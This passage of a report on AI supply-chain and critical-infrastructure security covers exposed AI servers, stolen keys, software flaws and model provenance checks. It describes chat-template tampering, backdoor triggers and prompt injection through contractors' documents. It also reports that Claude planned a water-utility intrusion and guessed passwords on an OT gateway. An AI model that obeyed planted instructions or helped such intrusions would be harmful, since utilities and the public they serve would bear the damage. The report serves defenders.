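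Attackers can also reach some servers that aren't directly on the internet. In August 2026 Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running AI agents. On some Windows computers, the flaw made Ollama accept requests from outside its own machine. According to Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, a malicious web page could then use a visitor's browser to send commands to Ollama and rewrite a model's chat template, adding hidden instructions to every later conversation. An attacker would only need an employee to open the page to tamper with a model that was clean when the company downloaded it.

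### How many servers are open?

The best-known count comes from SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys that found about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries. Other counts are far lower but also narrower in scope. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covered a single day, and Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* searched only web addresses with AI-related names.

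| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne and Censys, over 293 days | Different Ollama machines seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Censys, one day in September 2025 | Machines that appeared to run Ollama | 21,100 |
| Censys, same day | The same, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | Ollama servers with no login | 12,269 |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026 (Cornelißen) | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |
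| Marr | Ollama servers in the sample of web addresses | About 5,200 |
| Marr | Those that answered the message "Hello" | 1,652 |

Most of the gap between the top two rows arises because SentinelOne counted machines over 293 days and Censys counted them on one day. Of SentinelOne's machines, 36% appeared only once. Some of those were probably machines already counted under another address, because home internet addresses change occasionally. About 23,000 machines, close to the number Censys found, produced most of SentinelOne's sightings.

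Decoys also inflate the counts. Security companies put fake servers online to watch attackers, and scanners can easily mistake them for real ones. Censys noticed that many of the machines at Amazon seemed to be running dozens of unrelated services, which real servers rarely do. When Censys removed every machine with more than 45 services, its total fell by half.

The remaining differences depend on how much proof the researchers required. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) warns that an open port, the numbered channel on which a server takes requests, doesn't prove that a model is behind it. Marr required an answer from a model and got one from 31% of the servers. Censys sent two questions to the 10,600 machines in its sample and got at least one answer from about 1,500, or 14%. Marr compares the 31% with an 18% result from Cisco in September 2025 and concludes that the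 problem is growing, but the two samples are too different to show that. Servers that didn't answer may have required a login, been too slow or had no model loaded.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reported that about 80% of the 1,100 servers Cisco's researchers found were "dormant", with no model running. A dormant server can still be unsafe, because a stranger can load a model onto an open Ollama server.

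On any one day, the number of real, open Ollama servers is probably much closer to 10,000 than to 175,000. But Ollama is only one product. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where programs take requests), only 2% of which had a login at the web-server level. That test may miss logins built into the applications. Marr found more than 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat program, and only 24 of them had no login.

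These scans are much worse at showing who owns the servers. SentinelOne couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines it found. Even when a server is known to be at Amazon, the customer could be a student or a hospital.

### What visitors do with an open server

Rapid7 found signs of outside access in the model lists of 4,209 (55%) of the 7,675 open servers it examined, according to Cornelißen. On 3,091 servers, someone had left a marker, sometimes with the server's own address in its name. These traces prove that outsiders changed the model lists, but not that they got any further.

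Decoy servers give a better idea of what visitors want, because their owners record every request. The security company GreyNoise ran fake Ollama servers from October 2025 to January 2026 and captured 91,403 "attack sessions". Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of these (88%) in eleven days. Whoever was behind them asked for more than 73 models and sent simple questions, such as how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for badly configured servers that would pass requests on to paid services such as OpenAI's.

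GreyNoise also recorded a campaign that tried to make the decoys contact an outside address, which is a way to test for a flaw. It says the people behind this campaign were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters". Very few people were therefore behind most of the 91,403 sessions, and none of the sessions was a break-in at a real organisation.

Other decoys attracted similar visitors:

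- Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a cheap miniature computer posed as a powerful AI server. A public scanning service listed it within three hours, and probing began an hour later. It received 113,000 requests in a month. Visitors tried to have it write an erotic novel and parse a microprocessor manual, and many searched for files of passwords.
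- Zenity recorded tens of thousands of probes between February and June 2026. The visitors checked which models were available and used no known flaw.
- Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, counted 426,832 requests to 14 decoys in four weeks. They came from 11,312 addresses, and only about 6% of those ever asked a model to generate anything. Roughly three-quarters of the requests just took stock of what was there.

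Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, interprets this kind of probing as a search for open models: "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." The decoys mostly support that interpretation, but they have no company network behind them, so they can't show what a visitor would do after finding one. A skilled intruder may also recognise a decoy and leave. In the experiment Kaspersky describes, one scanning program had begun checking for fake servers by the third week. Kaspersky's editors were surprised that nobody in the experiment had tried to run code, and suspected that the logs were incomplete.

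### Reselling other people's access

Open servers are worth money because AI computing is expensive. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a business that the security company Pillar Security traced through its own decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. It had three parts:

1. Automated programs searched the internet for open AI servers.
2. Between two and eight hours later, on average, other machines tested the servers that the search had found. They checked which models were available and how good the answers were.
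3. A website sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, only some of which came from the resale business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate group looking for servers with connected tools. One of the two busy addresses in GreyNoise's data, the source of 30,514 sessions, is in a network range that Cohen and Fogel link to the resale business. Pillar and GreyNoise were probably watching some of the same people, so their totals shouldn't be added together.

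The bills are largest when the thief uses someone's account with a cloud provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases from Mandiant, Google's incident response company. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and some lost $1 million before they cut off the thief. The victims included transport, financial, retail and technology companies. Such a bill could be a serious financial problem for a small water utility, but it wouldn't interrupt the water supply.

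Some attackers now use AI to automate the whole process of attacking exposed AI systems. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Amazon has also found AI agents searching for open gateways that hold API keys, according to *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (Digital Matters, 2026).

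### What connected tools add

Developers often use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect language models to tools that search files, query databases or run commands. The program that carries out the model's requests is called an MCP server. If the server is open to the internet, an attacker may be able to use the tools without going through a model.

SentinelOne found that 48% of the Ollama machines in its data advertised "tool-calling", which it treats as the most serious risk it found, but the figure probably overstates the danger. The label means that a model on the machine can request a tool. Ollama returns that request to the program that sent the question, and any tool would be run by that program, not by Ollama. A stranger who queries Ollama directly therefore gets the tool request back and gains nothing from it. The danger comes from complete applications that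 put the model, the tools and the tools' passwords behind the same unprotected entry point.

Flowise and Langflow are programs in which users build AI workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. Marr found that 92 of more than 2,650 Flowise servers exposed their workflows, as did 25 of more than 300 Langflow servers. One Flowise server displayed a long list of saved credentials. Flowise hid the passwords, but a visitor could probably have used the connected tools, which would have logged in with those passwords. Another server offered tools for writing files and running code. Marr didn't try them, so it's unknown how far an intruder could have got.

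Suppose Ashmere gave its planner an assistant that could search the office copy of the historian and file work orders. A stranger who reached the assistant could ask which pumps were in poor condition, or file a false order to take a healthy one out of service. The attacker would not need to exploit a flaw or use malicious code, because Ashmere built the assistant to carry out such requests.

### Flaws in AI servers and workflow tools

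Attackers have also used software flaws to run their own code on AI servers. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and US federal agencies have to fix each one by a set date. One of the programs below is in it because of a flaw that needed no login:

- Langflow had a function for checking code that users submitted. The check itself could run part of the code (CVE-2025-3248). CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 5 May 2025, and version 1.3.0 fixed it.
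- Ray spreads AI work across many machines and accepted jobs without a login (CVE-2023-48022). In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using this for months to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Ray's developers disputed that it was a flaw, because they had designed Ray for closed networks.
- Flowise could run text from a tool's connection settings as program code (CVE-2025-59528). The security company VulnCheck reported attacks in April 2026.

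Ollama has had serious flaws too. One from 2024 (CVE-2024-37032) lets an attacker write files to the server and then take it over. LeakIX found that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it counted were still vulnerable. A missing login makes such flaws worse because an attacker can reach them directly.

A newer Ollama flaw, CVE-2026-7482, lets attackers steal secrets without running any code on the server. A specially made GGUF file makes Ollama read past the end of the model's data into other parts of its memory. The attacker then uses Ollama's normal model-publishing function to send the leaked memory to another server. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* says the attack takes three requests and no login. The leaked memory may contain API keys, passwords and other people's conversations.

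Ollama fixed this in version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, but the release notes didn't present it as a security update. The security company Cyera made the flaw public on 5 May, 69 days later, according to NewMaxx (2026). Until then, many owners had no reason to hurry to update. Cyera's estimate of 300,000 exposed servers is far above any of the one-day counts, and it doesn't show how many were running an old version. Cyera didn't report any attacks that used the flaw, and owners would have little evidence to check for one because Ollama doesn't log requests by default, according to LeakIX.

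CVE-2026-25874 affects LeRobot, Hugging Face's library for controlling robots. A robot can send its camera images and sensor readings to a more powerful computer, which runs the model and sends back movement commands. The two exchanged some of this data in Python's pickle format over a connection with no login, so anyone who could reach the computer could run code on it. This too is a reported flaw, not a known attack, and people mostly use LeRobot for research and teaching. But it is unusual among AI flaws because the vulnerable computer already controls a physical machine, so an intruder would not have to cross an office network to reach one.

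### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

Microsoft (2026) published three cases in August that show what attackers do once they are inside an AI server.

The first victim ran LiteLLM. The malicious packages of March and October played no part here, since the attackers probably got in through two flaws in an exposed gateway. One flaw allowed a logged-in user to run commands through a function for testing tool connections (CVE-2026-42271). The other, in a web library called Starlette, could let a request get past the login (CVE-2026-48710). The attackers then worked outward from the gateway:

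1. They read the settings that the gateway had received when it started. These included AI providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the login for its database.
2. They installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, and removed competing miners.
3. They used the stolen login to open the database, which ran as a separate cloud service, and searched it for more keys.
4. They added a remote-access key of their own so that they could return.

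The move to the database matters most because the attackers got from an AI component into a different system with a password that the component needed for its work.

Another victim used RAGFlow, which lets a language model answer questions from an organisation's documents. Microsoft couldn't tell which flaw the attackers had used to run code. They changed the program to send them a copy of any AI provider's key that someone entered, and installed no mining software. An administrator who suspected a theft and replaced the key would have given them the new one too, so the server has to be clean before anyone changes its keys.

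The remaining case involved Kestra, a program for automating tasks. Attackers probably bypassed its login through a flaw (CVE-2026-49869) and created a task that ran their commands. They could also read other containers' settings, which often include passwords, on the same machine. Microsoft calls Kestra an AI workload, but many organisations use it for work unrelated to AI and would have been equally exposed, so this case is weak evidence about the risks of AI components.

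### What a leaked key opens

An attacker with a valid key doesn't need to find an open server. Programmers leave keys in public code or in the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser, and programs write them into logs. Malicious packages such as the altered LiteLLM and Trivy releases collect them in bulk. Choda's *Microsoft Azure OpenAI Abuse 2025* describes a group that gathered Microsoft customers' keys from public sources and sold access to OpenAI's models through those customers' accounts. Microsoft made its lawsuit against the group public in January 2025.

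A key that works only for an AI API lets a thief use the model. Depending on the provider, the thief may also be able to open files and conversations saved in the account, but the key doesn't give access to the customer's own network.

A key to a cloud account can be far more dangerous, because companies often get their language models from the same cloud provider that runs their databases and websites, and one badly restricted key may cover all of these. In the Google cases, the most common way in was a stolen or exposed cloud credential, according to The Hacker News. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, broke into a cloud machine with a badly configured key and moved from there to an AI API. In another case, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to read private code and then probably exploited a flaw in a web application. Once inside, attackers searched code, logs and databases for more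 passwords. Some used permissions meant for automated programs to issue themselves temporary credentials for more powerful accounts.

The intruders in these cases moved laterally, but they got in with cloud credentials, and AI computing was one of the things they stole. They could have used the same credentials against a company with no AI, so most of these intrusions don't show that AI APIs are a good way into a company.

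Google also describes an attack in which UNC6993 set up a page inviting people to join a group of language model users. The page sent them to the real AI service and asked them to copy text from there and paste it into the page. The text contained a token proving that the user had already logged in, so UNC6993 could get into the account without a password or a second login step.

The damage to Ashmere depends largely on which kind of key its engineer stored in the gateway. A key that works only for the language model would expose little more than some draft work orders. But if the engineer used a general key to the utility's cloud account, and Ashmere keeps a backup of the historian there, the thief can read years of pump data and look for passwords to the systems that produced it.

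## Has any of this reached power, water or other critical services?

Attackers reached critical services repeatedly in 2026, and in a few cases they disturbed a town's water supply or stopped a power plant. But as of 5 December 2026, no attacker is publicly confirmed to have reached an operator's OT through a model, an AI package or an AI API. In the cases where the entry point is publicly known, attackers got into OT through a controller that anyone could reach over the internet. Attackers used AI as a tool in several of the cases.

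### How far the attackers got

News reports often treat a stolen password at a power company and a stopped generator as the same kind of event. A ladder with four rungs makes the cases easier to compare:

1. Exposure: an operator runs a vulnerable component, or an attacker holds its secrets, but there is no sign that anyone has used them.
2. Office or cloud: an attacker has entered the operator's office network or cloud accounts.
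3. OT: an attacker has entered the computers or controllers that run the physical process.
4. Physical effect: the process itself has changed, for example because water pressure fell or a generator stopped.

If an operator connects a controller directly to the internet, an attacker can start in the operational technology (OT) network without going through the office network.

| Case | Furthest point confirmed | Way in | Role of AI |
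|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, telecoms and rail companies in the files stolen in March 2026 | Exposure | Mostly Trivy, a security scanner | LiteLLM may have exposed some of them |
| European Commission, March 2026 | Cloud | Trivy | Possibly a tool early in the campaign |
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, January 2026 | Office | Not stated | Attacker's tool |
| JERA, a Japanese power producer, November 2026 | Company systems of an unstated kind | Not stated | None reported |
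| Two Swiss operators, reported November 2026 | Systems of an unstated kind | Not stated | Attacker's tool |
| US operators attacked with ARTEX and similar tools, autumn 2026 | Incidents of an unstated depth | Not stated for individual victims | Attacker's tool |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | OT | Controllers open to the internet | Attacker's tool |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Physical effect | Controllers open to the internet | Not established |
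| British power plant, summer 2026 | Physical effect | Not stated | Not established |

### Stolen secrets and office break-ins

The files that TeamPCP collected in March contain secrets from the build pipelines of the energy company Fortum, the railway company Deutsche Bahn and several telecoms companies, but nobody has reported a break-in at any of them that used those secrets. The files are also weak evidence about AI packages, because most of the exposure came from Trivy, a security scanner. The AI package LiteLLM may well have exposed an infrastructure operator, but the published figures don't identify one.

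The attackers who breached the European Commission used what they stole, but they got in through Trivy, which is not an AI component. The cloud account they entered wasn't connected to any pumps or turbines, so the breach doesn't show whether the same attackers could have reached operational technology elsewhere.

JERA, Japan's largest power generation company, announced on 29 November that an outsider had accessed 428 "items". These may include email addresses and information about business partners, according to *Japan’s JERA power company says it was hacked* (Martin, 2026). JERA had not confirmed whether the intruder saw anything that could seriously affect the electricity supply, or explained how the intruder got in. We therefore can't tell whether an AI component was involved.

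The clearest example of attackers using an AI component to get further into a victim's systems is still the LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated, where the attackers went on to a separate database. That victim is not known to run a critical service. Google's LLMjacking cases included transport companies, but the attackers usually got in with an ordinary cloud credential.

### The water utility in Monterrey

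Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit Security, which discovered the campaign, asked Dragos, an OT security company, to examine the attack on the utility.

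The attacker used two commercial AI systems. Claude, Anthropic's model, planned the intrusion and wrote most of the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* picks up the story after the attacker had entered the office network in January:

1. The attacker asked Claude to explore the network.
2. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems. Staff can also use its web page to monitor and control equipment. The attacker had not asked about industrial systems, but Claude recognised the server as a valuable target.
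3. Claude noticed that the login page asked only for a password. It read the manufacturer's documentation and made a list of default passwords and others that this utility might plausibly use. It then tried them automatically.
4. None of them worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had got into the OT network.

Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written scripts. The main one was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. Dragos recognised its techniques from public sources, but the speed of the work was unusual. Claude identified the link to OT within hours of the attacker entering the office network, and in two days it turned a basic program for controlling compromised machines into a well-developed one.

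The attacker used Claude and GPT as tools, which didn't depend on the utility having any AI of its own, and Dragos reports no malicious model or package. But the case shows what could happen after an intruder gets in through an AI component. Someone who broke into Ashmere Water's inference server to mine cryptocurrency might know nothing about waterworks and have no interest in them. An AI agent exploring the network for that person could still find the nightly link to the historian and explain what it was.

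The attacker in Monterrey did not get past the gateway's password, but it was the only barrier between them and a system for controlling equipment, because the login page was reachable from the office network. Dragos concludes that firewalls, segmentation and passwords will become less effective on their own as AI improves, and that operators also need to monitor their OT networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but an operator would still be unwise to depend on one password.

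In its investigations of real attacks, Dragos has not seen AI autonomously break into and disrupt infrastructure. It also found that current models add no new techniques specific to operational technology (OT).

### AI-written scripts and the summer's attacks on controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a more direct approach, in which attackers used AI to write scripts for Siemens S7 controllers. These controllers run equipment in factories, power stations and waterworks. The warning is titled *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (CISA number AA26-231A).

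The attackers use public scanning services to find controllers exposed to the internet. Many run outdated software, or still have a default password or none at all. The attackers then combine AI-written code with a free library for communicating with Siemens controllers. The resulting script looks like an ordinary monitoring tool, but it can read and change the controller's memory and the program that runs the equipment.

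The attackers have reached operational technology (OT), where they have read and written data on controllers. The agencies think the attackers are mostly studying their targets and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption. The agencies name no victims and describe no physical effects. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and food.

AI saves the attackers time and expertise. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks, who said that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before attacking it. But the attackers get in through the internet connection, so an owner who removes it stops the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the script.

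Attackers had already been doing damage through exposed controllers for months. On 7 April, US agencies warned about a campaign by hackers linked to Iran. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) said attackers were exploiting operational technology (OT) at drinking water and wastewater systems and had disrupted some of it. On 22 July, an update to FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) widened the warning from Rockwell Automation controllers to others, including those from Siemens and Schneider Electric.

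In July, CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 exposed systems in the water sector, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The typical target was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, which utilities use to reach remote equipment such as pumping stations. CISA counted systems that attackers targeted, whether or not they got in, and said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

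A few of them affected equipment or service. In Georgia, an attack on 27 July briefly disrupted the Clayton County Water Authority's OT, and officials told residents to boil their water until tests showed it was safe. In New Jersey, operators at two utilities temporarily lost remote access to their equipment and ran it by hand, but customers noticed nothing, a state spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive. Sabin reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that utilities elsewhere had to work manually for long periods because the hackers had changed the controllers' passwords.

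The most serious physical effect was in Britain, where a power plant stayed offline for four days after an attack by suspected Iranian hackers (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices the hackers accessed were still unknown in late August. Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

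The five agencies describe the AI-written scripts as a means of reconnaissance and preparation. They don't link the scripts to any of the July disruptions, although the scripts and the boil-water notices both involve exposed controllers and became public within weeks of each other. The attackers may have used AI in those disruptions too, but they didn't need it to reach a controller on an open modem. Nobody has reported that an AI package or model was the entry point.

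### ARTEX and the warnings of late 2026

ARTEX, the tool used to publish fake Llama models on Hugging Face in November, is much better known for its use in breaking into organisations. It is a free program that runs a team of AI agents. A person describes a goal, and the agents turn it into commands, run them and try something else when a command fails. Its developers released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses.

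According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), criminals were using ARTEX by August, and it was no longer on GitHub after 8 October. By then it had spread too widely for the removal to have much effect. A search of web records from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control pages, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belong to researchers and professional testers rather than attackers.

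On 1 December CISA reported "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) doesn't give the number of incidents, and a spokesperson wouldn't tell Greig how many federal agencies had been breached (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). CISA also doesn't say which systems the attackers entered or whether any were operational technology (OT).

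Four days later, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) said that such campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. It did not name any victims or attackers. The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order directs agencies to use that term for AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), not because the attackers have a new kind of system.

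The FBI says these attacks stand out for how quickly the agents make decisions, revise failed requests and use passwords they have just found. It lists familiar methods, such as searching for login pages, trying likely passwords on many accounts and probing email servers. The APIs it mentions are ordinary web interfaces, such as the one for a company's personnel software, not AI APIs. The list contains no malicious models or AI packages.

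The FBI warns that attackers take over accounts and API tokens that belong to programs, because activity from these accounts and tokens blends in with normal business. The keys in an AI gateway are one example, as are the passwords of a backup system or a website. A future investigation could therefore trace one of these attacks to an AI gateway, but the FBI has not reported such a case.

Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by people using AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Swiss agency confirms AI-assisted attacks breached critical infrastructure operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and the attackers got into two of those. The agency reported no major disruption and did not name the operators. How the attackers got in and what type of system they reached remain unknown.

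CISA says the new tools change the speed of attacks and the number of targets, but not attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts.

### Is the danger already visible?

People who think the danger is already clear can point to how much access attackers have gained and how fast they now work. Greig reports that Canadian officials described incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. At the European Commission, security staff received their first alerts five days after the attackers had stolen the key. With five days inside a utility, AI agents working as fast as the attackers in the Canadian incidents would have had ample time to look for a route to the controllers.

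Tests also suggest that AI is becoming better at planning attacks on OT. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks on those targets. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best US model with downloadable weights succeeded 5% of the time and the best foreign one 36%, so attackers who run their own models don't yet have the strongest abilities. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported that Claude helped to develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use in another test.

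This is good evidence that an intruder in an office network is more dangerous than before. But Frenos measured only plans, and a plan can fail on equipment that behaves differently from its description. Neither the tests nor the fast break-ins show that AI components are a common way in. Speed makes every entry point more dangerous, including a stolen gateway password, but it doesn't make an attack through a gateway more likely than one through an ordinary login page.

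Sceptics offer three more familiar explanations for the record: network segmentation keeps intruders out of operational technology (OT), attackers who do reach it exploit ordinary remote-access weaknesses, and victims report too little for anyone to know what else has happened. The cases support some of these explanations better than others.

The evidence is strongest for remote-access weaknesses. The Siemens warning, the New Jersey incidents and CISA's count of more than 100 targeted water systems all involve equipment that was open to the internet. An attacker who can use a search to find a waterworks controller connected to a modem has little reason to publish a malicious model and hope that a utility downloads it.

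There is much less evidence that segmentation has stopped an attack that began with an AI component, because no documented intruder entered a utility through one and was then blocked by segmentation. In Monterrey, the attacker could reach the gateway but couldn't get past the password. Most of the other attackers wanted data, credentials or computing power, and may never have looked for OT. Good segmentation should work as well against an intruder who enters through an inference server as against any other, but this is an inference from how networks work, not a finding from the cases.

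Incidents are under-reported. Public accounts of the attacks on JERA, the British power plant and the Swiss operators omit how the attackers got in, and one of those attacks could have begun with an AI package. Investigators may also miss this kind of entry point. If someone steals a database password from an AI gateway and uses it a month later, the database's records will show a valid login, and the report may list only a stolen password as the cause.

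But the unknown cases could just as easily have begun with a phishing email as with an AI component. It is also unclear how many utilities run models or AI gateways, so the lack of confirmed cases could mean that attacking through them is difficult, that few operators run these systems yet, or that nobody has traced an attack to them. Controllers exposed to the internet are the more urgent problem for most operators today. An operator that has taken its controllers offline has closed the easier route, so it would have more reason to worry about its AI servers.

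### Wrong advice from a tampered model

An attacker could also cause harm without entering any network, by supplying a model that gives operators bad advice. This would need no malicious code, and network segmentation wouldn't stop it, because staff would apply the advice to the equipment themselves.

Suppose someone publishes a pump-failure model that works well on ordinary readings but underestimates wear when a pump runs hot for several days. The harm at Ashmere might develop like this:

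1. The engineer tests the model on old records, which contain few hot spells, and finds it accurate.
2. After a good first year, the planner stops sending mechanics to inspect pumps that the model rates as healthy.
3. In a heatwave the model misses the wear on two pumps, and nobody inspects them.
4. The pumps fail when the town needs the most water.

An attacker who published the model couldn't easily choose which utility used it or when the pumps failed. Ashmere's controllers might also stop an overheating pump automatically, whatever the model predicted. The attack depends on staff relying on the model so much that they drop their other checks.

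A language model could do harm faster if operators asked it what to do about an alarm. Fogel and colleagues' experiments with doctored chat templates provide the best evidence that such an attack could work technically, since a hidden trigger made the models answer questions wrongly while they still answered well without it. But the experiments used general factual questions and didn't test whether a trained operator would follow a wrong instruction about a valve or a chemical dose, or would notice that it conflicted with the instruments.

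The attacks on US controllers show that hiding a problem from operators can be useful to an attacker. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the FBI and CISA saw hackers change the logic in controllers so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without setting off an alarm. Operators would see normal displays and have no reason to act. But these hackers were already inside OT and altered ordinary control software, so the attacks don't show how likely someone is to mislead operators with a model.

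An attacker might not have to tamper with the model. The FBI warns that hidden instructions in an email, an invoice or a customer's message can trick an AI tool that reads it into doing something unauthorised. If Ashmere's assistant read contractors' reports, an attacker could hide a line in one of them telling it to record a worn pump as repaired. Comparing the model's files would not reveal a problem, because the model would still be the one Ashmere had chosen.

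There is no publicly confirmed case of a tampered model misleading the operators of a critical service. This is weaker evidence of safety than the lack of confirmed break-ins, because a wrong forecast leaves no unknown login or strange program for investigators to find. Models also make mistakes when no one has tampered with them, so after a pump failure most utilities would probably blame an inaccurate model and replace it. To check for tampering, they would need to have kept the exact model file and the readings it received, so that an investigator could compare the file with the publisher's copy and rerun the forecast.

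## How can an operator check where a model or package came from?

When an operator downloads a model or package, it needs to know whether the file is what the developer meant to release. An investigator faces the same problem later, because comparing a suspect file with the publisher's copy requires knowing which copy is the publisher's. Four checks help, and each proves more than the one above it.

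| Check | What it proves if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Pinning | The operator asked for one particular version |
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody recorded earlier |
| Signature | A particular person, company or program vouched for the file |
| Build attestation | According to whoever signed the statement, a particular process made the file from a particular source |

None of these checks proves that the file is safe, because an attacker can sign a malicious model and an honest developer can sign one with a dangerous flaw.

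### Pinning and hashes

An operator who pins LiteLLM to version 1.82.6, for example, gets that version and nothing newer.

The code behind a version number can change. Attackers moved Trivy's version tags on GitHub to malicious code. PyPI had a smaller gap. It doesn't let anyone replace an existing file, but until July 2026 someone with a stolen token could add a new file to a years-old release. Willison quotes PyPI's Seth Larson, who says that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old and knows of no attack that used the gap.

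A hash, also called a digest, identifies a file by its contents, because any change to the file changes the hash. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If an operator records the hash when it approves a file, the installer can reject a different file that later appears under the same label.

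For packages, the operator keeps these hashes in a lock file, which lists every package to install, including those that other packages require. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, doesn't create a lock file because it records only names and versions. For models, Hugging Face gives each saved version of a repository an identifier calculated from its contents, and a program can request the model by that identifier.

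Hash checks are weakest when the operator first records the hash. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* suggests copying it from the package's page on PyPI. Anyone who did that for the malicious LiteLLM release on 24 March would have recorded the malicious file's hash, and every later check would have passed. After that attack, LiteLLM used its own website to publish the hashes of releases it had audited, which gave customers a second source for them.

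### Signatures and build attestations

A publisher signs a file with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the file. A valid signature also ties the file to whoever holds the private key. The operator has to know whose signature to expect, because a program that accepts any valid signature will also accept an attacker's.

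Publishers who sign with their own private keys have to store them for years without losing them or letting anyone copy them. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for long-term storage. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a certificate that links the login to a temporary key. The certificate expires within minutes, and the publisher discards the key after signing. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a customer checks a model by entering the expected identity and the login provider that confirmed it. Publishers therefore need to protect the login account as carefully as they would a private key.

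A build attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates three kinds of claim that a publisher can sign. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs used to make it, such as the training data, and a generic property claim gives some other fact, such as a test score. CoSAI acknowledges that a publisher may lie in any of them, but the signature identifies who lied, so customers can stop trusting that publisher.

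A model could have a hidden trigger even if its attestation were accurate, because the attestation might list a public dataset in which somebody had planted bad examples. Once somebody discovered those examples, operators could use the attestations to find out which of their models had been trained on them.

If a package's developers use PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, PyPI can show an attestation of which pipeline published a release. A release without an attestation should make customers suspicious when earlier ones had it.

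### Signing a model made of many files

A model is harder to sign than a package because it is usually a folder of separate files. Suppose Ashmere Water replaces its cloud service with a language model that it runs itself. It downloads weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. If the publisher had signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the current weights with an old chat template that had a known flaw, and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI recommends a single signature for the whole collection:

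1. The publisher calculates a hash for each file. It can split very large files into sections and hash them at the same time.
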